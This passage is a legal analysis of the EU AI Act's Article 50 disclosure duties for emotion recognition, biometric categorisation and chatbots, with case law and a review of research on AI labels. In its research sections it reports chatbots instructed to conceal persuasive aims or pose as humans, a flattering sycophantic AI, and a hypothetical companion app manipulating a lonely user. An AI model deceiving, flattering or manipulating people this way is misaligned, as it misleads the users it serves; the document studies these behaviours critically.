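The insurer could try to avoid the problem by telling every caller that it "may" analyse emotions at some point. The Commission permits early notices, but callers would not learn from this one whether a system is operating on their call. A company that already plans the analysis can tell callers so at the start of the call, even if the software runs only at night.

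If the insurer now runs the software on calls recorded before 2 August 2026, it should inform the callers first, because it is using an emotion recognition system now, even though the recordings are old. The European Commission does not require companies to label deepfakes they made before that date, but it makes no similar exception for old recordings.

### The Budapest Bank case

In February 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority, NAIH, fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about 650,000 euros, for analysing the emotions of people who phoned its customer service. The AI Act did not yet exist, so NAIH applied the GDPR. It had learned of the software by chance during another procedure, according to its summary of the case, *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the European Data Protection Board published. The investigation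 began in September 2021 and covered the period since May 2018, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022).

The bank recorded all customer service calls. Every night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each customer's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees used the ranking to choose whom to call back and ask what was wrong. The system kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

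Lawyers at the firm CMS describe the case in more detail in Chambers' *The Current Regulatory Framework for AI-driven Voice Analytics* (2022). The software evaluated the speed, volume and pitch of people's speech and the length of their pauses. The developer treated the exact method as a trade secret, and the bank did not know which characteristics determined the ranking. The bank wanted to prevent complaints, keep customers and make the work of nearly 180 call centre employees more efficient. It also used the results to rate the quality of the employees' work.

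The bank did not tell callers at the start of a call that software would analyse their voice and evaluate their emotions, or that the bank might phone them back as a result. Its privacy notice listed only quality assurance and complaint prevention as purposes, and contained nothing of substance about the voice analysis. Customers also had no technical means of objecting. According to the EDPB's summary, the bank knew that customers lacked both this information and a means of objecting when it planned and operated the system.

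The bank had concluded in its own impact assessment that the analysis posed a high risk to customers' fundamental rights, but it offered no real measures to reduce that risk. It relied on its legitimate interests as the legal basis without properly weighing them against its customers' interests. The authority did not accept that being able to employ fewer people justified restricting customers' rights. The bank also could not expect people who objected to stop using its telephone service.

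The authority also doubted that the software worked, because the software had found no recognisable emotion in 91.96% of cases. The CMS lawyers suggest in Chambers, however, that finding even a tenth of the angry or desperate customers who need immediate help could be a significant benefit. The percentage is weak evidence for either conclusion, because most people who phone a bank may be calm, and the figure does not show how often the software was right about the remaining 8%.

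The authority found that the bank had breached the GDPR's rules on lawfulness, purpose limitation, transparency, the right to object and data protection by design. It ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to continue the rest of the processing only if it complied with the GDPR. Liber and Bereczki (2025) report in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that a court later upheld the decision.

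Lawyers differ on how strictly the decision limits other companies. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine* stresses that the authority did not declare AI analysis of customer calls unlawful in general, though the authority hinted that only freely given consent could justify it. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022) reads the decision as stricter, allowing companies to use AI to assess people's emotions only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the possible harm, such as when treating some patients.

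### What Article 50(3) would have added

Article 50(3) would have required the bank to tell callers about the emotion recognition before the software analysed their voices, most naturally at the start of the call. The bank's silence was already unlawful under the GDPR, which required it to inform them. But companies often put data protection information in a long document on their website, and the bank might have thought a paragraph there was enough. That would be much harder to defend under Article 50(3) and the rule that notices must be clear and distinguishable.

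A notice saying "We use emotion recognition on this call" satisfies Article 50(3), but callers would not learn from it that the bank ranks customers by anger and phones some of them back. Article 50(3) also gives callers no right to refuse the analysis. They could hang up, but would then lose the telephone service that the Hungarian authority wanted customers to be able to keep.

Even a perfect announcement would not have made the system lawful, because the bank would still have lacked a valid legal basis and a way for customers to object. If the bank had used the software to rate its employees by their emotions, Article 5 would now prohibit this, whatever the bank told them.

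### How companies give the notice

Public examples of emotion notices are scarce. Zeeg displays a separate warning for phone agents with emotion recognition, but only to the business that sets up the agent. Callers hear the ready-made AI notice, which does not mention emotions. A doctor's practice that overlooks the warning could therefore open every call with a valid AI notice and still break Article 50(3).

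This division of work follows the Act, but Zeeg knows when an agent uses the feature, so it could automatically add a suggested sentence to the greeting, as it does for the AI notice, and let the practice adapt it.

For calls that employees answer, the CMS lawyers in Chambers recommend a short but substantial announcement before the caller is connected, with a reference to the full privacy notice, because reading out the full notice would take at least 10 to 15 minutes. Once connected, callers could tell the employee that they do not want the analysis, and the employee would mark the call so that the software skips it. The lawyers also advise companies to tell customers when the analysis is the reason for a call back. They wrote this in 2022 with the GDPR in mind, but an announcement that names the emotion analysis would also satisfy Article 50(3).

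## Biometric categorisation and the duty to tell people about it

Article 50(3) also covers biometric categorisation systems, which the Act defines as AI systems for assigning people to specific categories on the basis of their biometric data. These data describe people's bodies or behaviour. Recital 16 lists sex, age, eye colour, tattoos, language and personality traits among the possible categories. If a camera above an advertising screen classifies a passer-by as "woman, 35 to 44", the company using it must tell her that it is running, even though it does not identify her or assess how she feels.

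The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems exclude categorisation by accessories, so software that guesses a woman's religion from the cross around her neck would not count as biometric categorisation. She might object to this more than to software that estimates her age, and data protection law could still restrict it.

### Categorising, identifying and verifying

An automatic airport gate verifies a traveller's identity by comparing her face with the photograph in her passport. A police camera that compares everyone in the hall with a database of wanted people identifies them, because it searches for a name to match each face. A camera that counts how many travellers are over sixty categorises them, because it compares each face with what is typical of an age group and assigns a label. Of the three, only the camera that categorises people falls under Article 50(3).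 Travellers may find the search for wanted people more intrusive, but the Act deals with that through its ban on some police uses and its requirements for high-risk systems.

Whether software identifies or categorises people can depend on how someone searches. In one of the Commission's examples, witnesses describe a thin woman in her mid-thirties with dark hair and brown eyes, and the police use software to find everyone in their footage who matches that description. The Commission treats this as categorisation because the software has no template of a particular woman's face. The police may be able to rely on the exception for criminal investigations. A shopping centre searching its footage for a lost six-year-old with red hair cannot use that exception, so it would need signs at its doors that mention such searches.

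### Photo filters and virtual try-on

The definition excludes a system that is both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. Under Recital 16, it must be technically impossible to use the ancillary feature without the main service, and a company must not add the feature to get around the Act.

The recital gives two examples of features that could qualify. Online marketplaces use filters that categorise facial or body features so that shoppers can preview a product on themselves. Social networks use similar filters to let people alter their pictures and videos before sharing them.

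An optician's website might classify a customer's face as narrow or wide so that virtual glasses fit it. The feature is useless without the glasses the shop sells, so the optician probably does not have to give a notice. But if the software also estimates her age to decide which frames to advertise, the exclusion no longer covers everything it does, because the website can display glasses on her face without knowing her age. The optician then has to tell her about the categorisation before she turns on the camera. The same would apply to a social network that used its photo filter to sort users by sex for advertisers.

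### Banned, high-risk and everything else

How strictly the Act treats biometric categorisation depends mainly on what the system infers:

| What the system infers from biometric data | Status under the Act | Notice under Article 50(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Race, sexual orientation or sex life, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or membership of a trade union | Banned, with narrow exclusions | Cannot make a banned use lawful |
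| Ethnic origin, genetic data or health | High-risk, with requirements from 2 December 2027 | Required since 2 August 2026 |
| Age, sex, hair colour and similar traits | Usually neither | Required since 2 August 2026 |

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28* explains that the ban covers systems that categorise people individually, not as groups. Its example is software that deduces someone's race from their voice. The Act exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and some categorisation by law enforcement.

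The categories in the first two rows are hard to distinguish. The Commission gives airport cameras that sort passengers by ethnic origin as an example of a high-risk system, while a system that infers race is illegal. A company would struggle to show that its software detects ethnic origin in a face without also detecting race. If it can't show this, putting up a sign at the terminal entrance won't make the system legal.

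The Commission does not treat systems that infer age or sex as high-risk biometric categorisation, because these traits are not among the sensitive data protected by Article 9(1) of the GDPR. Hogan Lovells and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* both read the draft this way for advertising. A system's purpose can change the result. For example, the Act's separate high-risk rules on migration may apply when border authorities use travellers' age and sex to assess the risk they pose.

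The Commission's Article 50 Guidelines state that Article 50(3) applies to any biometric categorisation the Act does not ban, whether or not it is high-risk. Companies must therefore tell people even when a system only categorises them by age or gender. The only exception is for criminal investigations.

This breadth makes it unclear whether the duty covers driver-fatigue cameras, which are not emotion recognition systems because tiredness is a physical state. A camera that classes lorry drivers as alert or drowsy from their eye movements still uses biometric data to put them in categories. Read literally, Article 50(3) requires the haulage company to tell the drivers about it. The company could reply that categorisation concerns lasting characteristics such as age, not a state that changes within minutes. The Commission's draft describes categorisation as a check for "some pre-defined characteristic",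 which does not settle the point. A sticker in the cab telling drivers about the system would be a cheap way to avoid the dispute.

### Age checks on adult websites

An adult website may ask visitors to look into their webcams so that software can estimate whether they are over 18. Such checks matter in France, where the state has lifted a suspension of its age-verification rules for pornographic sites, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation at the shop, age verification online*.

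A website that estimates visitors' ages from their faces has to give them a notice. The Commission gives facial age estimation as an example of categorisation that is not high-risk, and Article 50(3) has no exception for obvious cases. The exclusion for ancillary features does not apply, because the same software works just as well on a betting site or a cigarette machine. A law that requires an age check makes the check legally necessary, but it does not create a technical reason for scanning faces.

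If the website buys the check from a specialist supplier, the website is normally the deployer, even if the scan takes place on the supplier's own page, because the website decides to use the system and sets its purpose. The supplier would also become a deployer if it used the scans for its own purposes, such as researching the ages of its clients' visitors.

The notice should appear where visitors choose how to prove their age, before the browser requests camera access. The browser's request alone is not enough, because it does not mention age estimation. The sentence "Software will estimate your age from your face" would be enough, and the website can put it in the instructions for the scan.

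The answer changes if the visitor photographs his identity card and the software only checks that his face matches the picture, which is verification. The website takes his age from the card, so it does not categorise him by his biometric data.

### A screen that counts its viewers

A shop screen that records how many women under 30 looked at an advertisement also needs a notice. The shop must give it as the deployer, unless an advertising company rents the space and decides what the screens measure, in which case that company is the deployer. The notice must reach everyone in view of the camera, including children and the shop's staff.

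Article 50(3) applies even if the deployer keeps only totals, because the advertising screen has to assign each viewer to an age group and a sex before it can add up the totals. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported that France's data protection authority, the CNIL, considered that smart cameras could operate without special supervision if they produced anonymous statistics with no direct operational purpose. The example was a system that counts metro passengers so that others can find the least crowded trains. Unlike the advertising screen, such a system does not need to sort the people it counts.

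A notice on the advertising screen itself comes too late, because anyone close enough to read it is probably already in the camera's view. The sign should hang at the shop's entrances or elsewhere outside the camera's range, and could read: "The advertising screens in this shop use cameras to estimate your age group and sex." If a screen faces the street, people approach from both sides and may pass it before they see a sign. The deployer then needs a sign on each side, or has to turn the camera towards an area that people reach only after passing a sign.

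### An exhibition that groups visitors by age

In an example from the Commission, a museum camera captures visitors' faces as they enter an exhibition room and assigns each visitor to an age group, and visible notices at every possible entrance inform them of this. The museum is the deployer if it decided to use the camera. It must also put a notice at any lift or side door, because visitors who come in that way will not see the sign at the main entrance.

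The camera is at the doorway, so visitors must be able to read the sign before they get there. A blind visitor needs the information in another form, such as an announcement at the ticket desk, and a school class needs words that children understand. The Commission's example mentions both the face scan and the age groups, which is more helpful than a sign reading "Biometric categorisation in operation". The museum could instead count the child, adult and senior tickets it sells, which would need no camera or notice.

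### Typing and browsing

A video platform that tries to detect children by predicting users' ages from the cartoons they watch and the accounts they follow does not have to notify them under Article 50(3), because the Commission excludes categorisation by social media activity. The platform must tell users if it predicts their ages from the rhythm of their typing, which is biometric data. The Commission also gives the example of a company that infers customers' gender from their keystrokes to personalise advertising.

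The Commission lists "click patterns" among behavioural biometrics, but it is less clear which click data this covers. The better reading is that it covers only how a person clicks, such as the speed and timing, because a list of opened links reveals interests and not a characteristic of the person's movements. On this reading, a platform that analyses which videos children choose does not have to give notice, but one that also analyses how quickly they tap does.

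The platform, as the deployer, should display the notice before it analyses the first keystroke, for instance beside the login fields. It can message people who are already logged in before it switches the system on.

### Age cameras in French tobacco shops

On 11 July 2025 the CNIL published its position on cameras that some French tobacco shops used to estimate customers' ages. PPC Land's *French data watchdog rejects AI age cameras in tobacco shops* reports that the cameras ran by default and scanned everyone within range, including people who were plainly adults. A green or red light showed the seller whether a customer seemed to be above a preset age of 18 or 21. According to Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025), the design was supposed to comply with data protection law because the devices did not store, record or send the images.

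The CNIL concluded that the cameras were neither necessary nor proportionate. Because the age estimate can be wrong, the seller still has to ask for proof of age, so the camera adds nothing to the check that French law requires. Sellers may even trust the camera's light and skip the check. Customers also had no effective way to object to the scan, and the CNIL feared that cameras in such ordinary places would get people used to surveillance.

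A supplier could answer that a camera set to flag anyone who looks under 21 might prompt a tired seller to check a 17-year-old who looks older. That benefit does not justify scanning a pensioner in the same queue. This objection is harder to apply to an adult website, where each visitor deliberately presents his face and the site can offer another way to check age.

The CNIL did not fine anyone. Under its position, the shops can still check ages with identity documents and certified age-verification apps. A sign at the door could have satisfied Article 50(3), which did not yet apply, but it would not have removed the CNIL's objections. A customer who read the sign would still have had to pass the camera to buy cigarettes.

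The CNIL applied the GDPR to the tobacco-shop cameras even though they processed images locally and did not keep them. This also weakens an argument that advertising companies could make, that images they delete at once fall outside the AI Act's definition of biometric data because it covers only personal data.

According to Biometric Update, the French anti-smoking group Génération sans tabac warned that the CNIL classified these age estimates as sensitive data. The trade publication replied that the group had misunderstood the technology. Their dispute does not affect the duty to notify people, because the AI Act's definition does not require that the data identify anyone.

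### What companies and regulators have published

The tobacco company Philip Morris changed its privacy policy in June 2025 to mention AI analysis of users' faces for age verification. The check can happen in an app or online, when people sign up or want to see product information. Vidonne (2025), in *Philip Morris introduces AI facial analysis for age verification*, notes that the earlier version mentioned only "computer analysis of your face". The new wording is more informative because it connects the face scan with AI and age. But few people read a privacy policy before a face scan, so Article 50(3) now requires the same information to appear next to the scan.

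Companies have little official wording to copy. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's guidance, *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*, mostly repeats the July 2026 Guidelines and contains no sample sign.

The English version of the AKOS text could mislead deployers in two ways. It refers in places to "biometric identification" systems, although the duty concerns categorisation. It also tells deployers to inform people of "how the system operates", whereas the Commission requires them to disclose only that the system is operating. A shop in Ljubljana therefore does not have to explain on its door how its software estimates age. AKOS mentions icons only for electronic communication, so the shop should use words on the door rather than rely on a picture of a camera.

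## Whether telling people makes a difference

A notice can meet every requirement in Article 50 and still help its readers very little. The case for requiring one on chatbots rests on four claims: people often cannot tell an AI from a human without help, they notice and understand the notice, knowing that they are talking to an AI makes them rely on it more sensibly, and the downsides are acceptable. Researchers have tested all four, though mostly with labels that differ somewhat from the notice the Act requires.

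### Can people tell without a notice?

In a Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges messages with a human and a machine and then decides which is human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran such tests with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The interrogator chatted with the human and the machine on a split screen for up to five minutes. Both tried to seem human, so a machine that interrogators could not tell from a person would be judged human in about half of its tests.

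The researchers told some models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They told the other models only to convince the interrogator that they were human. They later repeated the test with 205 people, and each game lasted fifteen minutes. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

| AI system | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
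|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, playing the character | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, playing the character | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without the character | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% | – |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% | – |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in almost three quarters of the games when it played a character, but in only about a third when it did not. Those who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than the rest. The obviousness exception will therefore not necessarily widen as the public learns more about AI, although Barata Mir's reading implies that it will.

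Unlike these interrogators, a shopper in a chat window isn't looking for a machine, which makes her easier to fool. But the shop's chatbot probably doesn't pretend to be a shy teenager, and chatbots that write in their usual style are easy to recognise, at least for people who take part in online studies. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about politics in the week before Article 50 began to apply. Afterwards, 98 to 99% said they had talked to an AI, including in the group that saw no label. The need for a notice depends heavily on how the provider presents the system. A chatbot presented as "Emma from support", with a photograph, is more likely to mislead people than one that lists five polished arguments for a policy.

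The results for voices are mixed. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 people made 2,968 judgements of short recorded conversations, after the researchers had removed any in which the AI identified itself. Listeners mistook the nine AI systems for humans in only 7 to 31% of cases, depending on the system, and correctly recognised human speakers in 87% of the English conversations and 70% of the Chinese ones. Familiarity with AI did help here, as the listeners who knew AI best were right 78.8% of the time and those who knew it least were right 64.2% of the time.

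People do worse when they hear only a voice reading a text. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners correctly identified AI voices only about 60% of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) concluded that copies of real people's voices can sound as real as the originals. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), listeners heard the opening seconds of scam calls and were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The study had only 22 listeners and 16 clips, so the exact figure means little. But gullibility cannot explain most of the errors, since the listeners also mistook many of the human callers for AI.

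Conversation probably explains the difference. According to Li and colleagues, people could recognise the systems they tested by their mechanical rhythm, weak emotion and unnatural manner, although their answers made sense. A scripted clip hides some of these faults. The conversational systems date from 2025 or earlier, so a phone agent on sale today may well be harder to recognise.

### Do people notice the notice?

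In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8% of people who saw an AI label and no other information about the chatbot remembered the label. It was hard to miss, because it appeared on a card before the chat and stayed on the screen in a banner. But 29.5% of people who saw no label also said they remembered one. Some participants evidently worked out that they were talking to an AI and then assumed they had been told, so a high recall rate is partly a measure of guesswork.

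People can only report what they noticed, remember and are willing to say, so the review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* recommends combining questionnaires with eye tracking, which records where people look. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) measured brain activity and eye movements while people looked at labelled faces for four seconds each. It concluded that whoever decides where a label goes also decides where viewers direct their attention. The result concerns pictures, but it fits the Commission's advice to place a chatbot's notice close to the field where people type.

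Results from sighted people are a poor guide to how labels work for users who cannot see the screen. In the interviews for *Signals of Provenance* (2025), five sighted participants came across single-line AI labels on online media, but none of the blind and low-vision participants did. One of them explained that the whole page was hard to navigate, so moving the label would not have been enough. Both groups had trouble finding explanations that took another click to reach.

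People may also notice a label and misunderstand it. According to *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, readers doubt headlines with this label even when the headlines are accurate or written by a person, because they assume that an AI did all the work. People are less likely to misunderstand a chatbot notice this way, because it only has to identify who is replying. But when employees and an AI share a chat, a customer who reads "AI chatbot" might wrongly assume that no employee will see her messages.

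The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of repeated exposure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants encountered the label in a single conversation, and the two researchers warn that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it. Their study cannot show whether someone who opens the same chatbot several times a day would still notice the label after a month. The Commission's worry about banner blindness therefore remains plausible but untested here.

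### Lower trust and better judgement

A notice that makes people trust a chatbot less does not necessarily help them judge its answers better. *Why we believe chatbots* defines trust as the willingness to accept and act on a chatbot's answers without checking them, and calls trust "calibrated" when this willingness matches how accurate and checkable the answers are. If a notice makes a man doubt everything his insurer's chatbot tells him, including the correct deadline for reporting a burst pipe, he may miss that deadline.

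An experiment could test whether notices help people judge when to trust a chatbot by showing the notice to only some people and varying the quality of the answers. If notices work as the Commission hopes, people who see one should reject more of the bad answers and still accept the good ones. Most recent experiments measure how far an AI can change people's minds, but not whether people were right to change them.

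Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instructed a chatbot to argue for one of 60 British policies using facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade. On a scale from 0 to 100, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and 13.1 points among those who did. The experiment was large enough to rule out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The obvious explanation is that people already knew the information on the label.

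That explanation does not fit the results of Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans a short AI-written text about a policy. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some nothing about the author. Of those told nothing, 39% thought a human had written the text and 31% thought an AI had. The AI label therefore gave many readers new information, and almost all of them believed it. The texts still shifted opinions by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. The data are from 2024, when people had less experience with AI.

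An unchanged opinion is not necessarily a failure, however. The texts were factual, and the researchers had corrected the errors in them. A good reason for a policy is just as good when a machine gives it, so a sensible reader might have no cause to discount it. A photograph, by contrast, is evidence only if the event it shows took place. This may be why the experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online* did find an effect. When AI-generated images were labeled, belief in what they implied fell by between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation.

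The results for conspiracy theories conflict. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI could talk people out of such theories equally well whether they thought it was an AI or a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) tested the same question with 554 British and American participants who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when they knew they were debating an AI, and by about 13 when they believed they were debating a journalist, a student or a trainee social worker. The chatbot had the same instructions in both cases.

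Ballot and colleagues had expected the reverse, partly because earlier research suggested that people worry less about embarrassing themselves in front of a machine. But their participants found the AI less neutral and more threatening to their self-image. The researchers suggest that people have grown more wary of AI, especially when the subject is their own health. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because it excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. It also compared telling people the truth with telling them an elaborate lie, with invented backstories and deliberate spelling mistakes, whereas most companies that leave out a notice simply say nothing.

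Even so, it is the clearest sign that knowing they are talking to an AI can change what people believe. The chatbot argued against conspiracy theories, and people who knew it was an AI resisted it more and so kept more of their false beliefs.

Something similar happened with advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, divided 642 people into three groups and used moral dilemmas from a New York Times column. The first group saw no advice, and 72.6% said they wanted it from a human expert rather than an AI. The second group read advice from the columnist and from GPT-4, labeled by source, and 53.2% found the columnist's more useful. The third group read the advice without labels, and 46.3% found the columnist's more useful.

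The large drop after the first group is hard to interpret, because the researchers asked that group whose advice they wanted but asked the others which advice was more useful. The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts. People chose the AI's advice about seven fewer times in a hundred when they saw the authors' names, although the advice was no worse.

Labels may not protect people from bad advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that flattered users and took their side in personal conflicts. A plain AI label changed neither what people thought of the system nor how strongly its advice affected them. More detailed warnings about flattery made people view the AI differently, but they followed its advice as before. The researchers suspect that flattery works by making people feel understood,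 and a warning does not remove that feeling.

### What disclosure costs

The best-known evidence that disclosure reduces sales comes from an experiment in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019). The experiment randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed before the conversation that it was a machine, purchase rates were more than 79.7% lower than when it did not.

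Customers who knew they were talking to a machine found it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. Luo and colleagues found that the negative effect of disclosure was smaller if the chatbot identified itself later in the call, or if the customer already had experience with AI. Companies in the EU can no longer delay the disclosure, because Article 50(5) requires it by the first interaction. But far more people have used AI now than in 2019, so more customers have that experience.

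The same year, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had almost 700 people play an online game with a human or a bot. The two players do best together if they cooperate, but each can gain by exploiting the other. The researchers told some people the truth about whether their partner was a human or a bot and misled others. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people thought the bots were human. People who knew they were playing with a bot did not overcome their prejudice against it, even after it had cooperated for many rounds. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* concluded that an automated helpdesk might help people faster if it could pose as human.

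Newer results suggest that disclosure puts people off less than it used to, at least when they choose to use a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British participants did not feel noticeably colder towards the chatbot when it was labelled, and any effect was smaller than 5.2 points on a 100-point scale. Intercom reported higher customer satisfaction with its introductory message but gave no figures. Neither result replaces Luo's 2019 sales experiment, because the British participants knew about the AI anyway and Intercom's customers had asked for help, whereas Luo's had received a call they may not have wanted. A company that sells by phone therefore has no good reason to assume that its customers will react as calmly.

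Disclosure also has greater drawbacks for some than for others. Gallegos and colleagues found that the labels had no overall effect on persuasion, but older people reacted more negatively to a text with an AI label than to the same text with a human one. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, a health authority that disclosed its chatbot would have lost almost half of the effect it could have had by lying about it. The disclosed chatbot still did clearly better than a conversation about an unrelated topic.

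Whether such losses are acceptable is partly a value judgment. Many of the sales that disappeared in 2019 depended on customers not knowing that the caller was a bot. A company has little claim to legal protection for income it earns only because its customers are mistaken. The case for nondisclosure is stronger when a bot gets strangers to cooperate or talks someone out of a dangerous belief about vaccines, because the people it misleads may benefit too. The Act makes no exception for such bots.

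### Does a notice leave manipulation untouched?

Critics can accept disclosure notices and still object that they make users, rather than companies, responsible for protecting users from manipulation. Suppose a companion app tells a lonely man that it is an AI and then flatters him into buying a more expensive subscription. He has to recognise the flattery, work out whose interests it serves and resist it, while the company can point out that it told him. The experiments support this objection. An AI label did not make a chatbot's arguments for a policy less persuasive, nor did it protect people from a chatbot that flattered them.

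Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, how it would argue, and that it was to conceal its aim. Support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other groups. These participants found the conversation more manipulative and silently argued against it more. In a related study, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who learned that a model was politically biased also found it less persuasive.

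People therefore seem to care more about what a system is meant to achieve than about whether it is an AI. Article 50(1) does not require providers to disclose a system's goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's political advertising rules, which require advertisements to name their sponsors, as a better model. The Commission's demand that an AI agent name the person it acts for is a small step in that direction, because a landlord who knows that an agent works for a tenant can guess that it will negotiate for a low rent.

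Disclosing the aim has drawbacks too. It makes honest persuasion harder, not only dishonest persuasion, and participants who saw the instructions also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A company could also state a harmless aim while pursuing a different one. And the experiment does not show whether people became better at judging what to trust or simply trusted the chatbot less. The chatbot was instructed to use facts, and the experiment did not test whether people rejected mainly its weaker arguments.

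For flattery, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* favours changing the product, for example by having the model ask questions that help users think a conflict through before it takes their side. The law also offers some help, because Article 5 bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, whether or not they carry a notice.

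Defenders of the notice can reply that even if it changes no one's opinion, it lets people choose whether to talk to a machine. A woman may not want to discuss her divorce with one, even if its advice would be excellent, and she no more has to justify this than a preference for one doctor over another. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt made a similar argument in Nature Middle East (2019), calling for a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever an interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

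The persuasion experiments can't refute this reply, because they hardly measured choice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to stay for at least two rounds of conversation, and they acknowledge that people in a real campaign could ignore the chatbot or leave. The 2019 sales experiment came closer to measuring choice. When customers learned that a machine was calling, most of those who would otherwise have bought did not. They may have judged the chatbot unfairly, but they were entitled to decide for themselves. Nearly three quarters of Meincke and colleagues' first group wanted a human adviser, and they could act on that preference only if they knew whether their adviser was human.

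A notice protects people's choice only if they have an alternative, and Article 50(1) does not entitle anyone to speak to a human. If a phone company answers every complaint with an AI, its customers learn that they are talking to one but still have to use it.

On balance, the evidence supports a more modest case for the rule than the Commission makes. People do mistake AI for humans, particularly when it plays a person, and they see a prominent notice, at least the first time. The drawbacks look bearable for services that people seek out, but less certainly so for cold calls. The evidence is weakest for the claim that people who know they are talking to an AI will rely on it more sensibly. In these experiments they mostly relied on it as before, and where they trusted it less, its advice was often good. The evidence is enough to justify correcting a false belief about who is talking, but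 not the Commission's hope, based on Recital 132, that the notice will also help people avoid relying on AI too much.

### When the system is reading the person

The argument changes for emotion recognition. No experiment is needed to show that people cannot detect the system unaided, because software that measures the pitch of a caller's voice gives no outward sign. The doubts about whether people notice a disclosure still apply, and may well be greater for a sentence in a phone greeting than for a banner that stays on the screen. But disclosure cannot help the caller rely on the software sensibly, because it assesses her and gives her no advice. Knowing about it might lead her to speak more calmly than she feels, which would protect her privacy a little and make the company's measurements less accurate.

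The argument that telling people gives them a choice is also weaker. A tenant whose kitchen is flooding cannot shop around for a repair line that does not analyse her voice, and Article 50(3) gives her no right to refuse the analysis. The notice is useful to her mainly because of other laws such as the GDPR, under which she can object only if she knows her voice is being analysed.

A person who has been told can also tell others. The Hungarian data protection authority discovered Budapest Bank's emotion analysis only by chance. If the bank had announced the analysis at the start of every call, any customer could have reported it.

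## Enforcement: authorities, complaints, fines and the first months

Anyone reporting a missing AI notice has to find the authority responsible for that system. National market surveillance authorities, which check compliance with EU product rules, are responsible for most AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises certain systems, mostly from large technology companies. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, covers AI systems those institutions use, such as a chatbot for visitors to the European Parliament.

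### Who supervises which chatbot

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed how supervision is divided in July 2026. The AI Office alone now supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, with exceptions such as some systems that banks or the police provide. The AI Office is also solely responsible for AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one that the Commission has designated because at least 45 million people in the EU use it each month.

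A shoe shop's chatbot usually runs on another company's model, so a national authority supervises it, whether the shop built the chatbot or rents it. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI develops both the product and its models. It also supervises Meta AI inside Facebook, for two reasons: Meta trains the model, and Facebook is a very large platform. For assistants inside such platforms, the Commission is supposed to look first at the risk assessments and audits already required by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards.

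The European Commission describes the AI Office's role in enforcing Article 50 as limited. The office supervises few companies, but they include the makers of the best-known chatbots.

It is harder to tell which authority is responsible when a shop answers Instagram messages with a rented chatbot. Instagram is a very large platform, but the chatbot runs on its supplier's computers and only sends messages through Instagram. A national authority should probably be responsible, because the chatbot uses the platform without being built into it, but the meaning of "integrated" in the Omnibus is open to dispute.

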